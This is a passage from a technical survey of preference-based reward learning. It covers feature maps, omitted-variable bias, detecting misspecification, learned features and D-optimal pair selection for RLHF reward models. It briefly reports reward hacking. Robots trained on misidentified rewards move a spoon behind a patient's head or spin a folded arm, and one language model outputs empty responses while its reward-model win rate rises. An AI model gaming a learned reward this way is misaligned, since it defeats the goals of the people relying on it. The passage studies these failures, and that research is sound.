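Basu and colleagues list the need for interpretable features as the main limitation of asking for reasons, and this limitation applies equally to swapping unmentioned features and to setting weights. If a neural network has learned the features and nobody can say what they measure, people can still compare whole options, but they can't explain a choice in terms the learner can use. The taxi company could not ask whether its rider had overlooked the pedestrians or didn't mind them, because it would have no feature it could identify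 as clearance.

A language model can supply some of the missing names. The ten named dimensions captured about 15 per cent of the variation among dilemmas and among films, and 15 named dimensions captured only 6 per cent of the variation among AI responses. Much of the rest may not affect anyone's preferences. If some of it does, people can reveal it through their choices, but nobody can ask them about it by name.

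## Where does the feature map come from, and what if it is wrong?

So far the taxi company has had the right three features and only had to learn their weights. In practice, someone has to find the features first. If the feature map lacks a feature, the company can't learn a weight for it from any answer.

### Writing the features by hand

Most designers of linear rewards list the features themselves. Shi and Knox give a procedure for this, in which the designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters until they reach a more fundamental one. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time", and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". The designer then picks something measurable for each fundamental objective, such as trip duration in seconds.

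This usually yields more variables than the reward needs, and some are expensive to measure. Shi and Knox therefore draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The designer gives every variable a cost and marks those that the reward must account for. A selection covers a variable if it includes that variable, or if the variable has causes and the selection covers all of them. The lowest-cost selection that covers every marked variable is the lowest-cost set that blocks every path from the graph's starting points to the marked variables. Standard maximum-flow algorithms find this set quickly.

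Suppose the taxi company has to account for trip duration, which costs 1 to measure, and passenger discomfort, which costs 10 because it requires a survey. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is the only cause of discomfort and costs 2 to measure. Speed (cost 4) and road surface (cost 5) both affect jerk, and speed also affects duration. The cheapest selection is duration and jerk, for a total of 3, compared with 11 for duration and discomfort.

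The method assumes that the designer knows the causal graph, and Shi and Knox report no experiments. Even when the feature map includes a variable, a linear reward may not be able to use it. For example, if discomfort grows with the square of jerk, no weight on jerk alone can reproduce it. The procedure can also miss a feature. In Shi and Knox's driving example, the measurable variable for "minimise collisions" is peak acceleration or jerk, but a taxi that passes smoothly within arm's length of a child does well on both measures.

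### What a missing feature does

Suppose the company makes this mistake and leaves clearance out of its map. The rider's true weights are still (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the company knows that β = 10. All its questions come from a district where the fast routes use a ring road, so a route that gains speed also gains 0.8 times as much clearance. In these comparisons, the true reward difference is

0.5Δ₁ + 0.3Δ₂ + 0.2 × 0.8Δ₁ = 0.66Δ₁ + 0.3Δ₂.

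With enough answers, the company fits a weight of 0.66 for speed and 0.30 for smoothness. The weight of speed has absorbed the contribution of clearance. The fit is perfect, so more answers from this district would only make the company more confident. The error appears when the taxi drives somewhere else:

| Situation | True Δ | True reward difference | Company's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-road district | (0.5, −0.9, 0.4) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
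| Empty streets, equal clearance | (0.5, −1, 0) | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Shortcut through a market | (0.3, −0.2, −0.8) | −0.07 | 0.14 |

The company overvalues speed even on the empty streets, where clearance doesn't differ between the routes. At the market, it expects the rider to choose the shortcut 80 per cent of the time, but the rider would choose it 33 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If a weighted sum of the known features predicts the missing one, each known feature's weight shifts by its coefficient in that sum times the missing feature's weight.

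Accurate predictions can hide errors of this kind even when no feature is missing. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 simulated comparisons and then trained robots to maximise them.

| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Task success, learned reward | Task success, true reward |
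|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most training movements approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward reducing the signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head received a higher reward than feeding the patient. The network had all the information it needed to learn the right reward. A designer who had supplied the absolute distance as a feature instead of the signed distance would have prevented this particular mistake.

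### Noticing that no weights fit

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that looks for signs that the map is incomplete. The robot estimates β together with the weights, which it scales to length 1. If some weights explain what the person does, the robot finds a high β for those weights. If none do, the person's behaviour looks random under all of them, and the robot finds a low β for every one.

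They tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not a feature, β was low for all weights.

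The method failed when the person was in a different position. Some movements that avoided the person now happened to avoid the laptop too, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop, as in the ring-road problem. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, because the other movements had not avoided the laptop. The method also produced false alarms. The robot's table feature rewarded pushing the cup down at once and keeping it low, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the feature was in the map.

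Comparisons make a wrong feature map harder to detect because each answer contains little information. With ten features and weights of either sign, any set of answers to ten questions fits some choice of weights perfectly, provided that the ten feature differences are linearly independent. Even random answers to 20 typical questions have a 50% chance of fitting some choice of weights perfectly. Noise makes detection harder still. If clearance varies independently of speed and smoothness, leaving it out shrinks the taxi's fitted weights by only about a tenth. A rider with a β of 9 instead of 10 would shrink them by the same amount, and the company rarely knows β that precisely.

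Repeating questions can help distinguish a missing feature from noise. For example, two pairs of routes might both have Δ = (0.2, −0.2) on speed and smoothness. In the first pair, the routes have equal clearance, and the rider chooses the faster one 60 per cent of the time. In the second, the faster route also has 0.8 more clearance, and the rider chooses it 88 per cent of the time. These are the same question under the company's map, which leaves out clearance, so a reliable difference between the two frequencies would show that a feature is missing. A few dozen answers to each would probably be enough, but the company could not find two such pairs in the ring-road district.

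A robot that detects when its features explain a correction poorly can at least avoid learning the wrong thing. Bobu and colleagues give an example in which a person pushes the robot's arm to straighten the cup, but the robot's only feature is distance from the table. An ordinary learner changes the weight on that feature and starts to oscillate. Their learner scales each update by the probability that its features can explain the push, so it mostly ignores this one, though it still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright.

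### Teaching the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) has the robot ask for help when β is low. The person then teaches the missing feature directly by moving the robot from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

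The feature's value should fall along the whole movement, so each earlier state should score higher than each later one. A movement of 39 states, the average in the experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to feature values instead of rewards. Extra terms pull the starting points towards one shared value and the end points towards another. The robot then adds the feature to its map with a weight of zero and returns to the correction it could not explain, which now changes the new weight.

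Ten such movements per feature were enough to learn several features well from 27 numbers describing the positions of the robot and nearby objects. The exception, a feature that penalised passing between two objects, was learned only roughly. The same method learned it in detail from fewer input numbers, so irrelevant inputs probably caused the problem. Rewards built on the taught features were closer to the true reward than those a neural network learned from the same number of full demonstrations.

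Twelve people who had not used the method before then taught three features in a simulator, and their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. But they all had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. A person who has just corrected a robot may not know which feature was missing, or may know it only as something like "comfort", which is hard to demonstrate from high to low.

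In a longer version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people taught every feature from scratch. This still usually beat learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in the simulator. Errors in several taught features can add up, and adjusting the weights can't correct them.

### Learning features from the comparisons

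A person who can't demonstrate a feature may still reveal it through choices. Katz and colleagues kept four hand-written driving features (staying in lane, speed, heading and distance from another car) and added a fifth, computed by a neural network. Training adjusted the network and all five weights to predict each driver's choices. For 14 of the 15 drivers, the extra feature improved predictions by 2 to 21 per cent on a separate set of 75 questions. The best routes also varied more between drivers, whereas the hand-written features alone had given nearly all the drivers the same route.

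The network had about 600 adjustable numbers, and each driver supplied 70 answers for training and 30 for checking. It probably worked with so little data partly because the hand-written features already explained most choices, and partly because the best five of 40 training runs were selected for each driver. Adding more learned features brought no significant improvement because they duplicated the first. The method that generated the questions used only the hand-written features, so it could not select pairs that would reveal the learned feature.

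A learned feature also depends on its inputs. The network received the distance to the other car but not whether that car was in front or behind, so one driver's learned feature treated the two positions alike. Adding an input that distinguished them showed that the driver preferred to be in front. The designer no longer had to define the feature, but still had to choose the network's inputs.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) learns the whole feature map. A fixed language model turns a task description such as "pick up the cup" into a list of numbers used as the weights, and training adjusts the features until their weighted sum predicts people's choices. The reward is still linear in form, but only φ is learned.

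### Asking a language model for features

Language models can propose features before anyone answers a question. In the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, two copies of Google's Gemini 3 play a stakeholder and a facilitator in a structured conversation. They list what people might want, discard anything that can't be measured with the environment's variables, and write the rest as short programs. For pandemic rules, the features might include the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The model also guesses each feature's range.

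The learner then generates comparisons by drawing values from these ranges, with the two options differing in at most two features. Because it draws the values independently, no listed feature can serve as a proxy for another, as speed did for clearance. But drawing them independently also makes many of the options physically impossible.

To test whether the comparisons add anything, the researchers gave Gemini a written description of someone's goals, of the kind a careful person might produce. In one condition, it wrote the whole reward function directly. In the other, it proposed features and then answered the comparisons itself, using the same description. The scores are rank correlations with the true reward, where 1 means the same ranking of real trajectories:

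| Task and true goal | Whole reward written directly | Features proposed, weights learned |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin dosing, minimise health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin dosing, minimise cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Motorway traffic, maximise average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The gain was largest where the direct method did badly, which suggests that the model was better at listing what matters than at weighing it. But writing the reward directly worked better when the traffic reward also counted safe distances.

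In separate tests with simulated people, the method used 1,000 error-free comparisons or 2,000 noisy ones, far more than most people would answer. No human judged any of the imagined options, and the paper leaves open whether people could reason about impossible ones.

Comparisons can't fix a proposed feature that has the wrong shape. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward that a language model wrote for a simulated walking robot. The model chose the right three quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height), but its reward penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which was a mistake in the task. If a feature measures how close the speed is to 1 metre per second, a positive weight penalises faster walking, and a negative weight rewards standing still as well as running.

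### Too many features

A longer list of features is less likely to miss one that matters, but each extra feature adds a weight to learn. The error-free binary search needs at most ten questions for three features, but may need 54 for ten features. When features duplicate one another, different sets of weights can also produce the same rewards, and no comparison can distinguish them.

When answers are noisy, irrelevant features get nonzero weights by chance. Suppose the taxi company adds ten features that the rider doesn't care about, all varying independently from 0 to 1, and collects 100 random comparisons with β = 10. By a rough calculation, each irrelevant feature typically gets a weight of 0.07, positive or negative. The model still ranks almost nine in ten ordinary pairs correctly, because these weights largely cancel. But a taxi that searches for the best route can push all ten features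 in whichever direction raises the estimated reward. Going from the worst setting of these features to the best raises it by about 0.5, as much as the whole range of speed does, with no benefit to the rider.

Tien and colleagues found a similar effect in the reaching task. The true reward depended on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. The robot folded its arm and spun. The robot's behaviour improved drastically, almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs removed, but the network's accuracy on new comparisons improved only slightly. A designer who judged the features by predictive accuracy would have seen little reason to remove the irrelevant ones.

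Irrelevant features can also lead the learner to choose worse questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated their method with the environment's raw variables in place of the proposed features. For insulin dosing, which has 96 raw variables, the rank correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one true reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 for the other, with the same number of comparisons. They explain that the learner kept choosing questions about variables on which its candidate rewards differed strongly, although those variables were irrelevant to the goal.

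If someone can say which features matter, the learner can keep the long list and ignore most of it. *Masked IRL* (2025) takes this information from a written instruction. In its simulations, a robot carries a mug and the person may care about one to five features. Giving the instruction to the reward model as another input was not enough, because the model still fitted accidental correlations. The method therefore adds a training penalty based on which features the instruction makes relevant.

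### Is the weighted sum itself the problem?

A linear reward model can fail even with a complete list of features if the reward is not a weighted sum of them. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the mini-golf study, replaces the sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over reward functions. The method assumes that options with similar features have similar rewards. The correlation between two options' rewards is roughly exp(−θd²), where d is the distance between their features and θ controls how fast the correlation falls with distance. Each answer therefore also changes the estimates for options with similar features.

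In mini-golf, a weighted sum of the shot's speed and angle is always highest at the edge of what the robot can do, so a linear model can never rank a target in the middle highest. Ten people gave eight targets different scores and answered 15 questions for each method. The Gaussian process predicted 74 per cent of their answers to new questions, and the linear model predicted 62 per cent. People rated the Gaussian process's shots 6.9 out of 9 and the linear model's shots 3.4. The ratings are better evidence than the prediction results, because each person answered only five test questions.

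Defenders of linear rewards can argue that the features should supply the nonlinearity. With speed, angle, their squares and their product as features, a weighted sum can peak at any single point, so the study compared the Gaussian process with a weak linear model. But eight arbitrary scores can create several peaks. A linear reward would then need the distances to the targets as features, and this robot had no information about where the targets were. The Gaussian process is most useful when the designer can't predict the shape of the reward.

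Both solutions need more answers. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster and the Gaussian process eventually caught up. Adding all squares and products turns three features into nine and ten into 65. Even if the learner could vary each of these separately, which it can't do with speed and its square, the limit for the error-free binary search would rise from 10 questions to 48 for three original features, and from 54 to 512 for ten. A Gaussian process has no list of terms, but it has to learn about every region of the feature space. If rewards change noticeably over a quarter of each feature's range, three features give 64 regions and ten give about a million. Bıyık and colleagues assume only a few features, although the reason they give is computing time.

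A flexible reward function does not make up for a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues (2022) point out that the chosen features limit which rewards a robot can learn, whether it combines them with a weighted sum or a neural network. For example, any function of speed and smoothness gives the same reward to two routes that differ only in clearance.

### When people judge by other concepts

All these methods describe an option by its measured features, but a person answers according to what they believe about it. Suppose the company has put clearance back into its map and shows the rider videos of two equally smooth routes. The first is 0.1 faster, but its clearance is only 0.1, against 0.5 for the second. Parked vans hide the pedestrians in the first video, so the rider believes its clearance is 0.9. By the rider's weights, the first route is worse by 0.03, but it seems better by 0.13, so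 the rider picks it 79 per cent of the time.

If the company already knows that speed has a weight of 0.5, it works out the weight of clearance from

0.1 × 0.5 − 0.4w₃ = 0.13,

which gives w₃ = −0.2. It concludes that the rider likes driving close to pedestrians. With the believed difference of +0.4 in place of −0.4, the same answers give the correct weight, +0.2.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, build a theory on this correction. In their model, a person values an option by a weighted sum of their own list of features, but gives feedback based on how strongly they believe each feature is present. A learner that knows the person's features and beliefs can recover the true values up to an ambiguity, because changing the weights in a direction at right angles to every believed feature list leaves the feedback unchanged. They call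 the model complete if every such change also leaves the value of every real option unchanged, which makes the ambiguity harmless. They prove that the model is complete if weighted sums of the believed feature lists can reproduce the feature list of every real option.

No learner has an exact list of a person's concepts. Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a different list if the resulting model is complete and a linear translation, consistent with the person's beliefs, turns the learner's features into the person's. A rider might judge routes by "calm", an equal mix of smoothness and clearance, which the company's map can express. Another rider might care about close shaves, which happen only when the taxi is both fast and near someone. No weighted sum of the three features captures this, so the company would need a new feature that combines speed and clearance.

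A longer list is more likely to allow such a translation, but the feedback then has to determine more weights, which makes completeness harder to achieve. Lang and Forré suggest building the list from a large pretrained model, which may already represent many human concepts. Their work is purely theoretical, and its main results assume that people can put a number on everything they see, a requirement that comparisons were meant to avoid.

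## How does the linear model enter the training of language models?

Developers who train language models on human preferences already take their features from a large pretrained model, much as Lang and Forré suggest. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

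Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind builds a reward model. A language model's last layer turns an internal vector into probabilities for the next piece of text. They remove this layer, and the rest of the network, called the backbone, turns a prompt x and a response y into a single vector. A new last layer, the head, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

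r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y).

The backbone is the feature map, and the head holds the weights w. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the answer sharpness β included in w. If the backbone stays fixed, the reward has the same linear form as the taxi company's, with responses in place of routes.

People usually compare responses to the same prompt, so any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in Δ. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt therefore doesn't change the answer to any comparison, even if the constant differs between prompts. The comparisons can show which of two poems is better, but not whether the model is better at poems than at tax advice.

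### Features that training can change

Developers usually train the backbone together with the head, so the linear head no longer limits which preferences the model can represent. Any reward function can serve as its own single feature, with a weight of 1, and a large enough network can approximate that feature. Asghari and colleagues found that replacing the linear head with a small neural network did not improve their ordinary RLHF methods, as one would expect if the backbone already supplies the nonlinearity.

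The individual weights also lose their meaning. Suppose a network computes two features, a and b, with weights 2 and 1. Another network that computes a + b and b, with weights 2 and −1, gives the same reward, since 2(a + b) − b = 2a + b. The second feature is b in both networks, but its weight changes from 1 to −1. It therefore no longer makes sense to try to recover the true weights, though it still makes sense to try to predict choices.

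These feature vectors typically have thousands of entries (4,096 in Wojtowicz and colleagues' study). None of the entries has a name, so people can't be asked about the features themselves.

### Pairs from a pool of samples

Nobody knows how to write a response that has a given feature vector, so the learner samples several responses to each prompt and picks a pair from them. The model that writes the responses therefore determines which questions people can be asked. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) defines the difference set as all the feature differences between sampled responses to the same prompt.

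Asghari and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt, which gives 120 pairs. But their feature vectors differ in at most 15 independent directions, so covering all 4,096 dimensions would take at least 274 prompts. Many pairs are also nearly useless. For a prompt asking whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative, the pair with the least expected information was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

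Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that if the candidate responses are near-duplicates, some directions can't be learned no matter how many comparisons people make. They rule this out by assuming that every prompt has candidates that differ noticeably in every identifiable direction. With eight responses per prompt and thousands of features, no prompt can satisfy this assumption, because eight responses can differ in at most seven independent directions. A linear learner only needs the pairs from all the prompts together to cover every direction, which is a weaker condition.

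More varied sampling enlarges the difference set, just as giving the taxi company more kinds of car does. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) drew responses from 30 language models in 12 families and randomly told each one to emphasise helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty.

### The information in one comparison

With a fixed pool and a fixed φ, a learner can calculate how much each pair would reveal about w. Let p = σ(w·Δ) be the probability that the person chooses the first response, and let a be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The log-probability of the answer is

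a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to w is (a − p)Δ. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter, is the average of this derivative multiplied by its own transpose. The average of (a − p)² is the variance of a yes-or-no answer, p(1 − p), so one comparison provides

I = p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ.

Here ΔΔᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is ΔᵢΔⱼ. The information from independent answers adds up, and after many answers the inverse of the total is approximately the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights.

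To choose a batch of pairs, the learner has to reduce this table to one number. D-optimal design uses the determinant, picking the pairs whose summed information has the largest one. The weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and this choice minimizes its volume, which is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) notes the connection with information gain. If the distribution over the weights is Gaussian, its entropy depends only on this determinant.

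The determinant suits features without names because mixing the features in a different but reversible way, as in the example with a + b, changes every batch's determinant by the same factor and so leaves the ranking of batches unchanged. But the determinant is always zero when there are fewer comparisons than features. With 4,096 features, every batch of 1,000 comparisons would score zero, so the learner has to add the information from earlier answers or from a prior.

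### Large differences or uncertain answers

The two factors in p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ pull in different directions. A long Δ increases the second factor, but it often makes one response the obvious winner, which reduces the first. Suppose there are two features, the current estimate of the weights is (4, 2), and the pool contains four pairs:

| Pair | Δ | w·Δ | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and obvious | (1, 1) | 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 |
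| Medium and fairly clear | (0.4, 0.4) | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 |
| Long and tied | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Short and tied | (0.1, −0.2) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The long, obvious pair and the medium pair point in the same direction. The medium pair's Δ is only two-fifths as long, but it provides about five times as much information because its answer is less predictable. Along a fixed direction, information is proportional to (w·Δ)²p(1 − p), which peaks when w·Δ is about 2.4. The best question in that direction is therefore one the person answers the same way 92 per cent of the time.

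If the learner can ask about two pairs, with Δ = (a, b) and Δ′ = (c, d), the determinant is

p(1 − p) × p′(1 − p′) × (ad − bc)².

The last factor is zero if the two differences are parallel. Shen and colleagues compare several selection rules, and four of them choose differently here:

| Rule | Pairs chosen | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain answers | the two tied pairs | 0 |
| Largest predicted reward differences | the obvious pair and the medium pair | 0 |
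| Largest determinant of the summed ΔΔᵀ, ignoring p | the obvious pair and the long tied pair | 0.0014 |
| D-optimal | the medium pair and the long tied pair | 0.0069 |

The two tied pairs would help determine the ratio of the weights but not their size, and the learner would need both the ratio and the size to predict how often people choose each response. The D-optimal rule avoids this problem, but it requires an estimate of p, which depends on the weights the learner is trying to find. It also favors pairs whose feature differences are large but cancel out, and people often judge such pairs inconsistently.

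### Choosing before anyone answers

Developers often send comparisons to annotators in one large batch, before they have any answers to estimate p from. Scheid and colleagues therefore leave out p(1 − p) and apply D-optimal design to ΔΔᵀ alone. They can do this because they assume that the weight vector and every feature vector have length at most 1. The reward difference is then at most 2, so p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25.

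This choice also helps prediction, because of the classical Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem. As *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states it, under a D-optimal design ΔᵀV⁻¹Δ is at most the number of features for every Δ in the set, where V is the average of ΔΔᵀ over the design. This quantity measures the uncertainty of the predicted reward difference, so shrinking the ellipsoid also limits the worst uncertainty in the pool.

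Scheid and colleagues measure the reward lost by picking the response that the learned weights rank highest, on the prompt where that loss is largest. With m features and n comparisons, their method keeps the expected loss to the order of m/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no method can improve on m/√n by more than a constant factor. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of nearly 18,000, even without the logarithm. Both require n to be at least m², or about 17 million comparisons for 4,096 features. Like Zhu and colleagues' bound, these bounds are more useful for showing how the number of comparisons scales than for planning a survey.

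In *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) extend the approach to machines that act in an environment when the learner does not yet know how that environment responds to actions. The learner first explores without human feedback. It then repeatedly picks two policies whose expected features differ most in the directions covered least so far, which greedily increases the determinant. People answer only after the learner has collected all the trajectories, so they can work in parallel, and the same trajectories can be used to learn several rewards. The bound on the number of answers grows as m²/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss, and exponentially with the largest total reward. Like Scheid and colleagues, they assume that φ is known and that the reward is linear in it.

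### Tests on language models

Shen and colleagues tested D-optimal design with a reward model that learns its own features. A language model first turned each prompt and response into a fixed vector. A small network with three hidden layers then computed the features, and a linear last layer scored them. In each round, the learner treated the current features as fixed, chose a batch of pairs, got their labels and retrained the whole small network.

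The experiments used three language models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters and two datasets of prompts, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. Each round drew 500 prompts and gave the learner 20,000 candidate pairs of responses, from which it chose between 125 and 1,000. Existing reward models, not people, supplied the labels. The learner ranked responses better, and its results varied less between runs, when it chose pairs by D-optimal design or by a version that also counts the information from earlier rounds than when it used the other rules. These two rules also made it better at picking the best of 500 responses. The results are learning curves, which don't give a single figure for the labels saved.

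Smaller batches worked better for the D-optimal methods, because frequent retraining lets them select comparisons using more current features and estimates of p. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts also generally improved learning, because it enlarges the difference set. However, a person asked to compare a poem with tax advice might not know what the question means, even though a reward model can easily score both.

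Han and colleagues object that the accuracy of the weights is not the real goal. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that the final model's shortfall is proportional, up to constants, to

tr(F Σ⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of comparisons and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. F describes how much a change in each parameter alters the model's responses, and Σ describes how well the chosen pairs cover each parameter direction. A design that minimises this trace puts more labels on the directions that matter for the model's behaviour. Suppose two directions are equally easy to learn, but errors in one cost 100 times as much. D-optimal design would split the labels evenly, while the trace criterion would put ten times as many on the costly direction.

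In a simulated linear problem with 12 features and 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, this design reduced the shortfall by 4 to 44 per cent compared with an earlier optimal-design method, and by 58 to 61 per cent compared with a one-batch version of a method that chooses pairs by the language model's own implied reward. Choosing pairs of responses that the starting model was likely to write performed poorly, since likely responses are not necessarily informative.

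The design was also tested on two real language models. GPT-2-large, trained to write positive film reviews from 175 comparisons, achieved a better balance between positive sentiment and staying close to the original model. For Pythia-2.8B, the design selected 80,400 or 96,480 of 160,800 existing human-labelled pairs. An automatic judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the resulting responses to a reference response more often than it did when the pairs were chosen arbitrarily. The human labels make this result useful evidence, but the experiment used at least half of the pool, so it shows little about how well selection works when labels are scarce.

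### Do selected pairs beat random ones?

Asghari and colleagues reported the largest saving. Their method matched ordinary RLHF with fewer than 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000, using answers from a simulator based on a larger language model. The method attaches 100 small networks to the backbone and asks about the pair of responses for which their predicted choice probabilities vary most. It also updates the language model continually as answers come in, while the ordinary method collects all its comparisons on responses from the original model. Continual training with random pairs already did much better than the ordinary method, so only part of the tenfold saving comes from choosing which pairs to ask about. They also project a thousandfold saving for a million comparisons by extrapolating the fitted curves.

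Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, isolated the effect of selection in continual DPO training and found almost none. They tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their selection rule first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most varied, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward differences. Across 27 combinations of task, model and judge, random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 and selected pairs in 10. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 55 per cent of the time after training on random pairs and 49 per cent after training on selected ones. Selection also made each cycle take 20 times as long.

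The rule tested prefers the obvious pairs that provide little information in the two-feature example, so this null result doesn't refute D-optimal design. Oh and colleagues suggest a more general explanation, which is that responses sampled from the current model already vary enough for random pairs to teach it well, so choosing pairs more cleverly adds little. They leave open whether this holds for models ten or more times as large.

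Selection did have one benefit in the tests, which was to make harmlessness training more stable for the smallest Gemma model. With random pairs, the model sometimes collapsed, and its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges. With selected pairs, its accuracy stayed within half a point of the original model's. Win rates alone would have hidden some of these failures. In one run, the model gave only empty responses by the end, while its win rate, as scored by a reward model, rose above 70 per cent.

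Melikidze and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about large reward differences. They compared nine selection rules, and the two that combined large predicted differences with uncertainty outperformed both random selection and rules based only on uncertainty. Their best datasets matched or beat those from fixed rules with as little as one-sixth of the labels. A pair with an obvious winner provides little information about the weights of fixed features, but it may still be a good training example when the network has to learn what a better response looks like. The pool of responses probably matters too, because responses from 30 different models differ much more in quality than responses from one.

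Except for Han and colleagues' experiment, which used existing human labels, these tests on language models used other models to make the choices. This is acceptable for comparing selection rules, but a model acting as judge may be biased. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) uses D-optimal design as a baseline and proposes a rule that counts only the information left after allowing for the judge's unknown bias. For example, if a judge might favour long responses, a pair that differs in both quality and length would count for less.

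The evidence so far supports selecting which pairs to label when the pool is varied, the features are already good and each label is expensive. It isn't enough to estimate how much selection saves in general. A developer with cheap labels and responses from a single model has little reason to expect selected pairs to work better than random ones.

### Guarantees when the features are learned

When φ is fixed, all the guarantees above hold if the true reward is a weighted sum of φ's features. If the true reward is not such a sum, the fitted weights depend on which pairs people saw, as in the ring-road district. Selection can make this worse because it favors unusual pairs by design, and the weights that fit those pairs best may not suit ordinary ones.

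When training changes φ, every Δ changes too, so a batch that was D-optimal under the old features may not be under the new ones. If the current features assign the same vector to a correct answer and to one with a subtle factual error, then Δ = 0 and the Fisher information is zero. A learner that follows the formula will never choose this pair, although a person's choice between the two answers could teach the network to tell them apart. Random selection would sometimes include the pair, which is a reason to keep some random pairs in every batch.

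A few results don't depend on φ. An answer to a two-way choice carries at most one bit, and comparisons within a prompt leave a constant for each prompt undetermined. A developer can also measure how well the reward model predicts new choices if the test pairs come from the distribution on which the model will be used.

Han and colleagues' theory also covers rewards that depend smoothly but nonlinearly on the parameters. It replaces Δ with the derivative of the reward difference with respect to every parameter, because a smooth function is nearly linear close to the true parameters. But the guarantee assumes that some setting of the parameters is exactly right and that the best fit is unique. It also requires a number of comparisons that grows with the number of parameters, and a language model with billions of parameters would need too many to collect.

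Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, make the number of uncertain parameters manageable. They write the parameters θ of the whole reward network as

θ = θ* + Az,

where θ* is a starting point from brief ordinary training and z is a list of only 200 numbers. The fixed matrix A contains the directions in which the parameters moved most during that training. The learner keeps a Gaussian distribution over z and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a method from robotics that replaces a curved function with a straight-line approximation around the current estimate. At each update, the network is therefore treated as a linear reward with 200 features, and these features are the derivatives of the reward with respect to z. The learner can then draw 100 values of z, turn each into a complete reward network,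 and choose the next question by information gain. Unlike a method that looks only at the last layer, this one includes uncertainty about the features.

They tested it on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons per task and small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. It predicted choices at least as well as four alternatives, including one that tracks uncertainty only in the last layer, and ran more than 40 times as fast as that one. Information gain was the only one of three rules for selecting questions that did at least as well as choosing them at random with all five methods. Machines trained on the rewards from the different methods performed about equally well, so the better predictions did not clearly improve behaviour.

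Zhou and Biyik did not test language models and say it is unclear whether the approach would work at that scale. Their main tests used simulated answers. When they used labels from many human annotators instead, none of the five methods predicted the choices well. They attribute this to the annotators' differing preferences, which a single Gaussian over one set of parameters cannot represent.

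## Can one feature map serve people with different preferences?

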